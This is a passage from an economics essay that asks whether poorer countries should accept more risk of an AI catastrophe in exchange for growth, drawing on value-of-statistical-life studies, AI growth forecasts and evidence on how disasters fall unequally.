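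With baseline growth of 2 per cent, people in the poor country would need more than 50 years to reach $5,700. Their expected lifetime utility is −150 without AI and +183 with it. Putting these numbers into the formula gives a meaningless risk limit of 182 per cent.

The problem is the calibration. American data on wages and safety show how people who consume around $40,000 a year trade money for small risks, but they provide no direct evidence about life on $2,000. The model fills this gap by assuming that γ stays at 2 at lower levels of consumption, which makes an extra dollar worth 400 times as much at $2,000 as at $40,000. Under that assumption, the drop from $40,000 to $2,000 removes more utility than the model estimates for life at $40,000 from the American data, so life at $2,000 has negative utility in the model.

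Economists have tried several ways around the problem. In a 2005 paper, *The Quantity and Quality of Life and the Evolution of World Inequality*, Gary Becker, Tomas Philipson and Rodrigo Soares combined income and life expectancy into one measure of living standards. They used a curvature of 0.8, and in their calibration life is worse than death only below about $350 a year. This works well for comparing countries as they are, but badly for evaluating a gamble on explosive growth. With γ = 0.8, permanent growth of 10 per cent and an r of 2 per cent, expected lifetime utility is infinite, so rich and poor countries alike should accept any risk short of certain death. Growiec and Prettner prefer a curvature above 1, which avoids this result.

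Jones and Klenow mostly avoid the difficulty by using logarithmic utility, under which average utility is positive in every country they study. But they concede in their appendix that some individuals in the poorest countries still have negative utility, which may understate welfare there. When they test higher curvature, they add a fixed amount to everyone's consumption before calculating utility, equal to 20 per cent of average American consumption for γ = 2. They chose a round number large enough to make life better than death in every country, including Malawi, the hardest case.

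In our example, this means treating people who consume $2,000 and $40,000 as if they consumed $10,000 and $48,000. After recalibrating to keep v at 6 in the rich country, the limits are 6 per cent there and 47 per cent in the poor country. Life in the poor country is now only just worth living, with a v of 1.25. People there have little to lose and a lot to gain from growth.

A better solution is to set ū separately for each country, using evidence on how people there value their own lives. Suppose this evidence gave a v of 3 in the poor country. With γ = 2, life there would be worse than death below a quarter of current consumption, or $500 a year. The poor country's limit would be 8.7 per cent, compared with 4.9 per cent in the rich country. Even unlimited consumption would justify a risk of only 12.5 per cent in the poor country and 7 per cent in the rich one.

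Using a different ū for each country would be a problem for a study like Jones and Klenow's, which needs a common scale to measure how much better off one country is than another. A risk limit doesn't require a common scale because it depends only on how the same people value two possible futures for themselves.

In both methods, γ is 2 and life in the poor country is worth living, but one gives a limit of 47 per cent and the other 8.7 per cent. The limits differ because the methods make different assumptions about how much people there value being alive, which an American calibration cannot determine.

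### Which inputs matter more than income?

The table repeats the main variations for both levels of curvature. Each row changes one feature of the original example. In the γ = 2 columns, we set v to 3 in the poor country because we assume that local evidence supports that figure.

| Change to the example | Rich, γ = 1 | Poor, γ = 1 | Rich, γ = 2 | Poor, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 50% | 4.9% | 8.7% |
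| Poor country would grow 6% a year for 40 years without AI | 36% | 36% | 4.9% | 2.4% |
| AI raises the poor country's growth only to 4% | 36% | 20% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| AI's benefits reach the poor country 20 years late | 36% | 40% | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| 10% growth lasts only 40 years in both | 24% | 35% | 4.8% | 8.6% |
| A year of life is worth 6 years of consumption in both | 36% | 36% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
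| Mortality falls to 0.5%, from 1% (rich) and 1.5% (poor) | 59% | 76% | 29% | 47% |

Curvature has the largest effect on the limits themselves. Raising γ from 1 to 2 cuts the rich country's limit by 31 percentage points and the poor country's by 41, far more than the 14-point gap due to income. Both countries would accept a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe if γ is 1, but neither would if γ is 2, unless AI also lengthens lives. A disagreement over a 10 per cent risk could therefore easily be about γ. Growiec and Prettner warn that the same parameter in these models describes how willing people are to shift consumption over time and determines how much existential risk humanity should accept. Evidence about saving may be a poor guide to how much of that risk to accept.

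The poor country can have a lower limit than the rich one if it expects enough growth without AI. With γ = 2, a poor country that expects 40 years of rapid growth has a limit of 2.4 per cent, half that of the rich country. Ordinary growth would take its people most of the way to the highest utility they can reach, so AI would mainly get them there sooner. The poor country also has the lower limit when γ = 2 and the gain from AI is smaller or comes later, and when γ = 1 and AI brings only 4 per cent growth.

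Large gains in life expectancy make both countries accept much more risk, but the poor country's limit stays above the rich one's. This gap could explain a real disagreement only if the new treatments reached the poor country and it could not get similar improvements from existing medicine.

Income therefore predicts which country should accept more risk only when the countries are otherwise alike, which they usually are not. Its effect also depends on v being lower in poorer countries. If v is the same everywhere, the 20-to-1 difference in consumption does not change the limits at either level of curvature.

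## Do people in poorer countries trade safety for income more readily?

The effect of income on the risk limits depends on whether v, the value of a year of life, is lower among poorer people. The evidence comes from wages, surveys and a few studies of real choices, and very little of it is from the poorest countries.

### The elasticity test

A year of life is worth roughly v times a year's consumption, and the value of a statistical life (VSL) is roughly that amount times the number of years a person has left. VSL therefore rises faster than income only if v rises too. If AI brings the same percentage gains to rich and poor countries, the limit on acceptable risk is lower in richer countries only if the income elasticity of VSL is above one, meaning that a 1% rise in income raises VSL by more than 1%.

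Jones's model predicts that the elasticity of VSL with respect to consumption is γ + 1/v, where v is the ratio of u(c) to u′(c) × c. A 1 per cent rise in consumption raises u(c) by 1/v per cent and changes u′(c) × c by 1 − γ per cent, so v rises by γ − 1 + 1/v per cent. VSL rises by one percentage point more than v because it is proportional to v × c. The elasticity should be higher among poorer people because their v is lower. With logarithmic utility, it is about 1.2 at the American v of 6 and 1.3 at a v of 3.

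An elasticity only slightly above one is weak evidence that v differs between countries, because differences in life expectancy can produce the same result. Suppose people in a poor country have 30 years left on average and people in a country 20 times as rich have 40. Even with the same v, VSL would differ by more than income does, and an economist comparing the two countries would measure an elasticity of about 1.1.

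### Comparisons across countries

Among people in rich countries, most estimates of the elasticity are well below one. American regulators typically assume that a 1 per cent rise in income raises VSL by 0.4 to 0.6 per cent. In *The Income Elasticity of the Value per Statistical Life*, Hammitt and Robinson (2011) accept that substantial research supports this range, but say that applying it to much poorer populations gives results that look "nonsensical". For example, Americans will pay about 1.6 per cent of a year's income to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death. With an elasticity of 0.5, people with one-fiftieth of the American income would pay about 11 per cent of theirs, despite having more urgent uses for the money.

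An elasticity of 2 has the opposite problem, because it would put VSL in the same country at only about three years of income, less than most adults there could expect to earn in the rest of their lives. This is further evidence against combining γ = 2 with an American ū for everyone.

The best estimates for comparing rich and poor countries lie between these extremes. In *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life*, Masterman and Viscusi (2018) analysed surveys that asked people in many countries what they would pay for safety. They found an elasticity of about 0.55 in richer countries and 1.0 in poorer ones. They had earlier analysed 953 estimates from studies of the extra pay workers receive for dangerous jobs. Outside the United States, they found an elasticity of about 1.1, statistically indistinguishable from one. But four-fifths of their estimates were American, and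 India and Pakistan were the only poor countries in the sample.

Robinson, Hammitt and O’Keeffe (2019), in *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis*, searched for studies from the 172 countries that had been low- or middle-income at some point in the previous 20 years. They found 26 that met their standards, from only 15 countries, none of which was still low-income. They then calculated the income elasticity that would connect each result to the American VSL. These elasticities ranged from 1.1 to 2.6, with a mean of 1.5.

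That mean is weaker support than it appears for the idea that poorer people accept more risk, because Robinson and colleagues first discarded 12 results they considered implausible, including any in which VSL was a higher multiple of income than it is in the United States. The elasticity is above one exactly when the multiple is lower than the American one, so every result they kept had to have an elasticity above one. They also discarded results below 20 times income, which would have given very high elasticities. They justified the upper cut-off on the grounds that poor people must spend more of their income on necessities. This is sensible, but it assumes the conclusion being tested.

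The estimated elasticity also depends on the starting point. American regulators use a VSL of about 160 times income per person, based mostly on wages. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mainly rich countries, uses about 100 times, based on surveys. Most of the results that Robinson and colleagues kept also came from surveys, and measuring them against the OECD's figure would give lower elasticities.

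Robinson and colleagues recommend a default elasticity of 1.5 for poorer countries and advise analysts to check whether their conclusions hold at 1.0. The World Bank has used 1.2. More recent guidance has not settled which value to use. Pega, Momen and colleagues (2026) produced interim figures for every member of the World Health Organization in *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses*, but they built on the 2019 recommendations and still had to extrapolate from richer countries.

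In the two-country example, increasing the elasticity from 1.0 to 1.5 raises the poor country's limit from 36 to 63 per cent. Cross-country research is therefore consistent with anything from no difference between rich and poor countries to a very large one.

### Crossing the water in Sierra Leone

Travellers between Sierra Leone's main airport and its capital, Freetown, have to cross an estuary. *Risky Transportation Choices and the Value of a Statistical Life* (León and Miguel, 2016) used these travellers' choices of transport to estimate VSL for people from rich and poor countries who faced the same options. The ferry cost $2 and killed about 4.4 people per 100,000 passenger trips. A water taxi cost $40, was 55 minutes faster and killed about 2.6. The helicopter was the fastest and most expensive option, and killed 18.

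For someone whose time is worth $30 an hour, the water taxi saves about $27 of time, so they effectively pay about $11 for its extra safety. If that is the most they would pay to avoid a risk of 1.9 in 100,000, their VSL is about $560,000.

León and Miguel surveyed 561 travellers about 1,793 trips. They estimated an average value of a statistical life (VSL) of $577,000 for Africans and $924,000 for everyone else. The Africans earned about $62,000 a year on average and the others about $99,000, so VSL was a little over nine years' earnings in both groups, which implies an income elasticity of almost exactly one. When they compared individual travellers, they found an elasticity below one.

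These results are fragile. If León and Miguel leave out travellers' opinions about comfort, noise and crowding, the estimates become $295,000 and $1.01 million, which would imply an elasticity of about 2.7. The abstract of their 2013 working paper, *Transportation Choices and the Value of Statistical Life*, reported an elasticity of 1.77. The estimates also have wide margins of error. The African travellers were an elite, and the Sierra Leoneans among them earned roughly 50 times their country's average income.

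Besides differing in income, the Africans were more likely than the others to say that they had little control over how their lives turned out, and people with this fatalistic attitude tended to choose riskier transport. Earnings, fatalism and expected lifespan together accounted for about a third of the gap in VSL between Africans and others. If fatalism makes people take risks, some of the apparent effect of income may be an effect of culture, which might not disappear as countries grow richer.

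### Clean water in Kenya

In *Spring Cleaning*, Kremer, Leino and colleagues (2011) studied much poorer people in rural western Kenya. A charity there sealed natural springs in concrete to keep out contamination, and the researchers randomly chose which springs it would protect first. They followed 184 springs and 1,354 households. Protection reduced diarrhoea among young children by about a quarter. Most households could choose between several water sources, so the researchers could see how much further people would walk to reach a protected spring.

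Households were not willing to travel very far to the spring. The average household valued a year of access at about 32 days of work. If households valued the spring only because it prevented diarrhoea and the deaths it causes, they would give up at most 35 years of work, or $769, to save one child's life.

The dollar figure is so low partly because households valued their time very little. Their answers to questions about money and walking implied that a day was worth about 9 cents, or 7 per cent of the local farm wage. If time were valued at a quarter of the wage, a child's life would be worth $2,715, and at the full wage about $11,000. Even 35 years of earnings is far below the American multiple of 160, so taken at face value the study suggests that v is much lower among poor people.

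But parents may not have known how much a protected spring improved their children's health. A child who had diarrhoea five times a year would have it about four times with a protected spring, and Kremer and colleagues point out that a parent could easily miss the change. Parents would find it even harder to connect a spring with a child's death, which is rare and may have several causes. Those who underestimated the benefit would not have walked as far for it, however much they valued their child's life.

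### Asking people in Ghana and Kenya

In 2019, the research organisation IDinsight surveyed 1,820 people in poor households in Ghana and Kenya. *Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods* (Redfern, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the results. Interviewers asked people to imagine a new disease that would kill 20 in every 1,000 people who caught it over ten years, and a medicine that would reduce the number of deaths by 5 or 10 per 1,000. Respondents could pay for the medicine in instalments over the same ten years.

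Those who understood the questions well enough would pay about $393, adjusted for local prices, for the smaller reduction, which gives a VSL of about $79,000. Applying an elasticity of 1.5 to the American VSL would have predicted only $14,000. The respondents consumed about $750 a year each, so their VSL was about 105 years of consumption. Their VSL implies an elasticity of about 1.1 when compared with the American figure and about 1.0 when compared with the OECD's survey-based figure.

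Redfern and colleagues estimate that respondents valued a year of life at between 3.9 and 5.3 years of their consumption, and they cite similar results from Burkina Faso and Tanzania. Jones's logarithmic utility function, with its American ū, would give a v of only about 2 for someone who consumed $750 a year. On this evidence, very poor people value their lives considerably more relative to consumption than the model implies, though perhaps still slightly less than Americans do. In the two-country example, the poor country's limit would then be between 39 and 45 per cent, instead of the 57 per cent that the American calibration gives for a country this poor.

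There are good reasons to doubt these answers too. More than a third of the sample failed at least one test of understanding. Among the rest, people first offered the larger reduction in risk said they would pay only about 50 per cent more than people first offered one half the size. Nobody actually had to pay, either. In the Kenyan study of springs, people's survey rankings of water sources implied a value nearly twice as high as their actual walking did, and the amount they said they would pay when asked directly was about six times as high.

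The table compares these results with the figure that American regulators use.

| People | What they gave up for safety | VSL in years of their own income |
|---|---|---|
| Americans | Mainly higher wages | about 160 |
| African travellers in Sierra Leone | Money and time | about 9 |
| Other travellers in Sierra Leone | Money and time | about 9 |
| Rural households in Kenya (for a child) | Walking time | at most 35 |
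| Poor adults in Ghana and Kenya | Hypothetical payments | about 105 (of consumption) |

The method used to estimate VSL seems to affect the result more than income does. The non-African travellers in the Sierra Leone study came mostly from rich countries, yet their ratio of VSL to income was a small fraction of the official American ratio. Comparing studies that use different methods in poor and rich countries can therefore produce almost any income elasticity. The Sierra Leone study avoids this problem because all its travellers faced the same choice, but hardly any of them were poor by African standards.

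### People who refuse to trade

IDinsight also asked the same people to decide on behalf of their community. They could choose a programme that saved the lives of six young children, or one that saved five and gave cash to poor households. If they chose the first, interviewers offered more and more cash. About 38 per cent still chose the first programme when the cash reached $10 million, according to GiveWell's *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots (2025)*. The share was 24 per cent in Kenya and 52 per cent in Ghana. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, paid for the survey and uses it to decide between health programmes and cash transfers.

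Some of these people doubted that the cash would reach anyone or that households would spend it well. GiveWell adds that others may have worried about looking callous. In 2025, IDinsight tried several ways to get more realistic answers, such as giving people time to think and rewarding them for predicting how others would answer. IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports that none of these methods made answers more consistent, and that about a quarter of the new Kenyan sample still refused any amount. Many explained their choice as a moral duty, according to IDinsight's *Measuring people’s preferences as a case study in shifting power*.

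Someone who would not trade a life for any amount of money does not fit Jones's model, in which v is always finite. But the same people presumably take small risks to earn a living, so they may object only to trading away other people's lives. That objection matters here because a decision about AI also affects other people's lives. IDinsight did not ask people in rich countries the same question, so we can't tell from the refusals whether poorer people are more or less willing to make this trade.

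### Low spending and low valuation

People in poorer countries often live with dirty air and water, and they and their governments spend little on improving them. Michael Greenstone and Kelsey Jack offer four possible explanations in *Envirodevonomics* (2015). Poor people may value extra income more than a cleaner environment. Improvements may be expensive. Politics may prevent governments from providing what people want. Market failures, such as a lack of credit, may stop people from paying for things they value.

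Only the first explanation supports the argument about AI. If a city's air is dirty because factory owners have influence over its government, the pollution is weak evidence of how much risk residents would accept in return for growth.

The lack of credit is especially important. A family with no savings that cannot borrow may turn down a $10 mosquito net because it needs the money for food this week, but it might not accept the same danger to be richer in ten years. Most of the gains from AI would come later, so evidence from people who are short of cash could exaggerate how much risk they would take for them. IDinsight used instalments to try to address this problem, and this may help explain why it found a higher VSL than extrapolation predicted.

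Mistakes about risk can make people seem to value safety more or less than they do. In Sierra Leone, 60 per cent of travellers thought the ferry was the safest option, although its record was worse than the water taxi's. Some of them probably chose it partly for safety, but a researcher who looked only at the true risks would interpret their choice as indifference to danger. With hypothetical questions, the usual worry is that people overstate what they would pay for safety.

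### The COVID-19 precedent

In 2020, governments had to make a similar trade-off for whole populations. In *The benefits and costs of social distancing in high- and low-income countries* (2021), Zachary Barnett-Howell, Oliver Watson and Ahmed Mushfiq Mobarak argued that social distancing was worth much less in poorer countries. They combined a model of how Covid-19 would spread with estimates of what people would pay to avoid the risk of death. People in poorer countries were younger, so fewer would die. They were also less able to give up income, because many worked informally and had no savings or social protection.

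This is close to the argument about AI, but the part about age does not apply, since an AI catastrophe would also harm the young. The size of the advantage from youth was also open to dispute. A younger population has fewer deaths overall, but shortages of oxygen and intensive care make the disease more dangerous at any given age. Distancing also immediately took income from people who needed it to eat, whereas slowing the most advanced AI would mostly delay future growth.

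Governments of poorer countries seem to have weighed safety against income differently during the Covid-19 pandemic. India ordered about 1.3 billion people to stay at home in March 2020, then lifted many of the restrictions in June while infections were still rising. Nigeria locked down its largest city, Lagos, and its capital, Abuja. Pakistan's then prime minister, Imran Khan, warned that a full lockdown would leave poor people hungry, and the country later relied on local closures. Tanzania imposed few restrictions. Some of these governments chose very strict measures at first despite their countries' low incomes, though the cost may have led them to ease those measures sooner.

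Rich countries did not follow VSL calculations closely either. Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4 per cent of a year's GDP to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. If this had prevented every one of those deaths, the country would have given up about 13 times its GDP per person for each, while the VSL that American policymakers use is more than 100 times GDP per person. The actual amount per death prevented was higher, because the measures removed only part of the risk, but the comparison suggests that a government's response to a large shared danger may be hard to predict from its citizens' VSL.

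### From small personal risks to a shared one

Estimates of VSL come from very small risks, often around 1 in 10,000. A 10 per cent chance of extinction is a thousand times larger. Multiplying the VSL of IDinsight's respondents by 10 per cent gives nearly $8,000, which is more than ten years of their consumption and more than they could pay. Economists have to use a utility function to get from the small risk to the large one, and the result depends on γ, which these studies do not measure directly.

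Another difference is that most studies ask what people would pay to become safer, which is limited by their income, while a country that goes ahead with AI accepts extra danger in return for a benefit. People usually demand much more to accept a risk than they would pay to avoid it. Robinson and colleagues note that economists do not fully understand why, so they left studies of what people would accept out of their review. If this gap is larger among poor people because they have so little money to offer, studies of what they would pay for safety would overstate their willingness to take risks.

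Someone who takes a dangerous job or a cheap ferry usually expects their children and community to survive them, but extinction would kill them too. IDinsight's results show how much this could matter. When respondents bought imaginary medicine, they would pay about a fifth more for a child under five than for themselves. When they decided for the community, they valued saving a young child about nine times as much as saving an adult aged 19 to 40. None of these studies tested how much growth people at different incomes would want in exchange for the risk of extinction, so the elasticity that matters most for AI remains unmeasured.

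## Would poorer countries receive the gains, and how would they bear the losses?

The two-country example assumed that AI would raise growth to 10 per cent a year in both countries. Economists who have forecast AI's effects across countries expect far smaller gains, with most going to rich countries. But these forecasts mostly concern AI like today's, while the risk of catastrophe comes mainly from more capable systems. A poor country deciding whether to support a slowdown needs to know how much it would gain from those systems and how badly it would suffer if they went wrong.

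### A century of development in a decade

The idea that AI could bring a century of development in a decade comes from the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), published in August. The claim is about expertise rather than income. Training enough doctors, teachers and farm advisers takes generations, and AI could make some of their knowledge available by phone much sooner. The World Bank does not forecast that incomes will grow as much in a decade as they would in a century at 2 per cent a year, which would require growth of about 22 per cent a year.

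Some early results are impressive. In Ghana, students used an AI mathematics tutor called Rori by text message, on basic phones, for two half-hour sessions a week. Over eight months they gained nearly a full year of learning, at about $5 each. In the Indian state of Telangana, farmers who received AI weather forecasts changed their plans. Some spent up to a third more on their farms, and others saved as much as $560. Clinics in Bangladesh used AI imaging to screen nearly 40 per cent more patients a day for a complication of diabetes.

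Other projects have gone less well. An AI tool in Nigeria recommended far too many laboratory tests because its developers had trained it on data from high-income countries. In Kenya, an AI business adviser helped small firms that were already doing well but made weaker ones perform worse, apparently because their owners followed generic advice that did not suit them. Evidence on health is especially thin. According to the World Bank, only 0.2 per cent of articles about AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of their care.

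### Forecasts of growth

Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, used an International Monetary Fund (IMF) model of the world economy to estimate how much each group of countries would gain. They assumed that AI would raise American productivity over ten years by 1.5 per cent in a pessimistic case and 4.3 per cent in an optimistic one. They then adjusted this boost for other regions according to two measures:

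- exposure, the share of workers whose occupations overlap heavily with what AI can do
- preparedness, an index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation

The model multiplies a region's exposure to AI by its preparedness for it, so a region with half the American level of each gets a quarter of the American productivity boost. About 60 per cent of jobs in advanced economies are highly exposed to AI, compared with 26 per cent in low-income countries, where more people farm or do other manual work. Low-income countries score 0.35 for preparedness, against 0.77 for the United States. The model then calculates how the change in productivity would affect investment, trade and total output.

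In the optimistic case, output after ten years is 5.4 per cent higher in the United States and 2.7 per cent higher in low-income countries than it would have been without AI. For low-income countries, that is less than 0.3 percentage points of extra growth a year.

Cerutti and colleagues also modelled a scenario where developing countries other than China have limited access to advanced chips and other AI technology, perhaps because of export restrictions. The American gain is then more than three times that of low-income countries. If developing countries instead raise their preparedness to the level of the best-prepared country in their group, the gap narrows but does not close.

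The World Bank considers a wider range of outcomes. In its most optimistic scenario for the 2020s, AI raises average growth from 1.2 to 3.6 per cent a year in advanced economies, but only from 4.1 to 4.9 per cent in developing ones. The table shows how much extra output these rates would produce after ten years. It also includes the IMF's estimate for Sub-Saharan Africa, which, according to Dunya News, applies "under the right conditions".

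| Forecast | Richer economies | Poorer economies |
|---|---|---|
| Cerutti and colleagues, pessimistic | 1.8% (United States) | 0.9% (low-income) |
| Cerutti and colleagues, optimistic | 5.4% (United States) | 2.7% (low-income) |
| IMF, in Dunya News | no figure | about 4% (Sub-Saharan Africa) |
| World Bank, most optimistic | about 26% (advanced) | about 8% (all developing) |

In the two-country example with logarithmic utility, permanent gains of 5.4 and 2.7 per cent would justify accepting a catastrophe risk of less than 1 per cent in either country.

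These forecasts are so far below Jones's 10 per cent a year because they assume that AI will do a limited share of people's work. Cerutti and colleagues compare two well-known estimates for rich economies. Daron Acemoglu assumes that over ten years companies will find it profitable to use AI for about 5 per cent of tasks, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel assume 30 per cent. Aghion and Bunel take the savings on each task from experiments published in 2023, and AI has become much more capable since then, so the forecasts could be far too low. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) discusses a 2026 White House report that puts the range of estimates for AI's effect on world output at 1 to 45 per cent.

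Growth of 10 per cent a year would probably require AI that could do nearly all work, including scientific research and physical labour. No forecast in the table covers that case, so none rules out such growth. But several of the reasons behind the forecasts of an unequal distribution would also apply to much more capable AI.

### Electricity, connectivity and skills

By April 2025, nearly 25 per cent of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with 4.7 per cent in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7 per cent in low-income ones. Only about a quarter of people in low-income countries use the internet, so about two in every thousand people there had adopted ChatGPT.

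More recent data on companies show a smaller gap. In 2026, the World Bank surveyed firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand and found that about a fifth of those with 5 to 19 workers used AI chatbots, compared with a quarter in the United States. But the survey left out the smallest firms and informal businesses, and more than half of workers in low-income and lower-middle-income countries work for themselves. It also included no low-income country. In those countries the spread of AI has "barely started", according to NL4WorldBank's *From predictions to practice* (2026).

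The obstacles to receiving AI's gains are often basic. Fewer than half of people in low-income countries have electricity. In Sub-Saharan Africa, about a third of rural schools have no regular power and 89 per cent of 10-year-olds cannot read a simple text. Of the 3.4 billion people without mobile internet, 3.1 billion already live within reach of a signal, but many of them cannot afford to use it, so building more phone masts would solve only part of the problem.

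Fixing one problem can also reveal another. When a group of clinics began using an AI tool to screen patients for diabetic eye disease, it rejected more than a fifth of the nurses' photographs because the rooms were too dark. Slow internet connections then kept patients waiting. A more capable model might read dark photographs better, but it would still need power and an internet connection.

The World Bank attributes about two-thirds of the expected productivity gap between advanced and developing economies to slower adoption, and the rest to differences in the jobs people do. Much of the gap could therefore close as countries invest in electricity, internet access and schools. These investments take time, and of the world's 25 low-income countries, only Rwanda has published a national AI strategy.

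### Who owns the chips and models?

A country can use AI widely while much of the income from it goes abroad, because its companies pay the owners of the models and of the chips that run them. Irwin and colleagues describe a division between a "Compute North", which has the advanced chips, and a "Compute South", which has to rent them. Governments in the Compute North can also tax the AI companies. The largest American AI companies expect to spend more than $750 billion on infrastructure in 2026, which exceeds Argentina's annual output.

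Users can still benefit a great deal if a service is worth more to them than it costs, as Rori's tutoring probably is at $5 a student. AI that could replace most workers is a bigger worry, because income would then go mainly to the owners of machines, few of whom live in poorer countries. World output could grow by 10 per cent a year while wages in Malawi hardly changed, unless owners or their governments shared the proceeds.

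### The loss of a labour-cost advantage

Many countries have grown by selling work done at lower wages than elsewhere. India and the Philippines, for example, created many jobs in call centres and back offices. AI can now do some of this work. One large online freelance platform reported that outsourcing to developing countries fell by 39 per cent in 2025. In South Asia, monthly job listings have fallen by about 20 per cent in the white-collar occupations that AI can most easily replace.

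Some researchers expect AI to increase outsourcing as a whole by making workers abroad more productive, and others find no effect. The World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) estimates that 4.5 per cent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries are at risk of automation, compared with 14.2 per cent in high-income ones. But the jobs at risk can account for a larger share of growth than of employment. In Kenya, finance, information technology and professional services provided only 2 per cent of jobs between 2006 and 2019 but 19 per cent of growth.

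Poorer countries could also lose manufacturing if robots can do more complex tasks, because companies would have less reason to put factories where wages are low. Cerutti and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Cristian Alonso and others in which better robots could shrink developing countries' economies while rich countries gained. For now, cheap labour gives some protection. Garment makers in Bangladesh seldom use automated sewing equipment that has existed for decades, because it costs more than their workers.

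If AI did close off this route to growth, a poorer country could lose from the technology even without a catastrophe. The country could not avoid the loss by refusing to use AI, because customers abroad would still replace its workers with AI. It would have reason to adopt existing AI quickly to stay competitive, but also to want the world to develop more capable systems slowly.

### Falling prices and open models

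Cheaper AI helps poorer countries. The price of using advanced language models has fallen considerably, and many developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A country can adapt such a model to its own languages and laws for a small fraction of the cost of building the original. For example, more than 60 institutions from 15 countries, led by Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence, built Latam-GPT by adapting Meta's Llama 3.

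Two Chinese academics interviewed in China Daily's *AI can speed up development of Global South* (2026) describe open models as a way for developing countries to avoid buying costly hardware, but they still expect an "intelligence divide" if those countries lack power, data and trained people. Cerutti and colleagues see some hope in China's DeepSeek, which built an advanced model at a much lower cost than its rivals. They compare it with M-Pesa, the mobile payment system that brought financial services to Kenyans who had no bank branch nearby.

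Poorer countries cannot be sure that this will continue. According to the World Bank, the share of notable new models that are open has been falling since 2020. Open models also carry their own risks, because developers cannot withdraw them once people have downloaded them. An international agreement to restrict the release of dangerous models could therefore close off one of the cheapest ways for poorer countries to get AI, depending on how capable a model must be for the restriction to apply.

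### What would a slowdown at the frontier cost?

Most of the benefits the World Bank describes come from AI that already exists. Governments in low-income and lower-middle-income countries mainly buy predictive AI for tasks such as forecasting floods or flagging suspicious contracts, which has little to do with the most advanced language models. Some of the most useful tools are small enough to run on a phone without an internet connection. One, called Nuru, identifies diseased crops from their leaves more accurately than government farm advisers. Countries could keep using and adapting these tools if the development of frontier AI slowed.

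A slowdown would still hurt poorer countries in some ways. Developers often make small models by training them to imitate larger ones, so slower progress at the frontier would eventually mean slower progress in cheap models too. More capable AI might also bring new treatments for diseases such as malaria and tuberculosis sooner, although drug companies would still have to test them on people. Most workers in poorer countries do manual jobs, which today's AI does little to help with. Robots that could farm and build might raise output there far more than chatbots, but they might also threaten those workers' livelihoods.

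How much a slowdown would cost poorer countries depends on how much growth more capable systems would bring. Suppose it postponed all of AI's benefits by two years, including those of existing systems. In the World Bank's most optimistic scenario, AI adds 0.8 percentage points a year to developing countries' growth, so their output would be about 1.6 per cent lower than without the slowdown. If AI would instead have raised a country's growth from 2 to 10 per cent, its output would be about 15 per cent lower.

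A government that opposes a slowdown because of its economic cost therefore needs to expect close to explosive growth, and to expect its own people to share in it. But AI that could do nearly all human work, including research, would be much harder to control than a chatbot that advises farmers. A government can't consistently count on the growth from such systems while judging the risk by the tools in use today.

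### Disasters that fall unequally

Extinction would kill everyone, but a disaster that killed only part of humanity could be much deadlier in some countries than in others, which affects how much risk each should accept. By Jones's reasoning, only each person's own chance of dying matters. In the original two-country example, the poor country's limit was 1.4 times the rich country's, so the two should accept the same chance of a disaster if it would kill 1.4 times as large a share of people in the poor country. With γ = 2, that share would have to be about 1.8 times as large.

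Researchers have studied who would gain from AI much more closely than who would suffer most from an AI disaster, so the best evidence on the losses comes from earlier crises. AI could, for example, help someone engineer a pandemic. The World Health Organization estimated that Covid-19 and its effects caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. About 53 per cent of them were in lower-middle-income countries, which had a little over 40 per cent of the world's people, and 15 per cent were in high-income countries, which had about 16 per cent. Deaths per person were somewhat higher in the poorer group, even though its population was much younger.

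Low-income countries had only about 4 per cent of Covid-19 deaths, with about 9 per cent of the world's people. Their populations are younger than those of richer countries, and many low-income countries do not record deaths reliably. An engineered virus might not spare the young as Covid-19 mostly did. Poorer countries also have fewer doctors and might have to wait longer for a vaccine. By the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of a Covid-19 vaccine, compared with about three-quarters of people in high-income countries.

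A financial collapse could do more lasting harm in countries with little money in reserve, although it would not usually count as an AI catastrophe because it would be unlikely to kill a large share of humanity by itself. The World Bank considers the current financial risks from AI high, partly because heavy investment could end in a crash. The poorest countries would enter such a crash with large debts and weak investment after a decade of shocks, including the pandemic and the wars in Ukraine and Iran, according to Axios. Few of their people have social insurance, and someone who lives on $2,000 a year may have to eat less if their income falls by a fifth.

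However, poor countries do not always suffer most in a financial crisis. In 2009, output fell by more than 3 per cent in advanced economies but continued to grow in Sub-Saharan Africa. African banks had fewer links with the banks that failed. An AI crash might spread through trade instead, because developing countries supply about half of world exports of the products used to build AI systems. Most of these come from middle-income countries such as China, Mexico and Malaysia. Among poorer countries, Vietnam would be much more exposed than Malawi.

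Cyberattacks could also hurt poorer countries either more or less than rich ones. The World Bank warns that old computer systems and a limited ability to detect attacks make developing countries more vulnerable. But an attack on power grids would disrupt less where most people have no electricity. The greatest danger may be in countries that have recently come to depend on a single digital system. If an attack shut down the mobile payment system M-Pesa, many Kenyans would have no bank branch to fall back on.

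## Is it fair to count poverty as a reason for accepting more risk?

A poor country may have good reason to accept a risk of AI catastrophe that a rich one would refuse. That does not entitle it to impose the risk on everyone else, or entitle richer countries to cite its poverty as a reason to go ahead with risky AI development. Some objections to the poverty argument concern only these questions of justice, while others would change what it is rational for a poor country to do.

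The case for respecting the gamble is that people in a poor country may understand the danger and still prefer faster growth. Blocking the gamble for their own good would then overrule their judgement about their own lives. This paternalism is especially awkward when it comes from people who already have the living standards that the others are gambling for.

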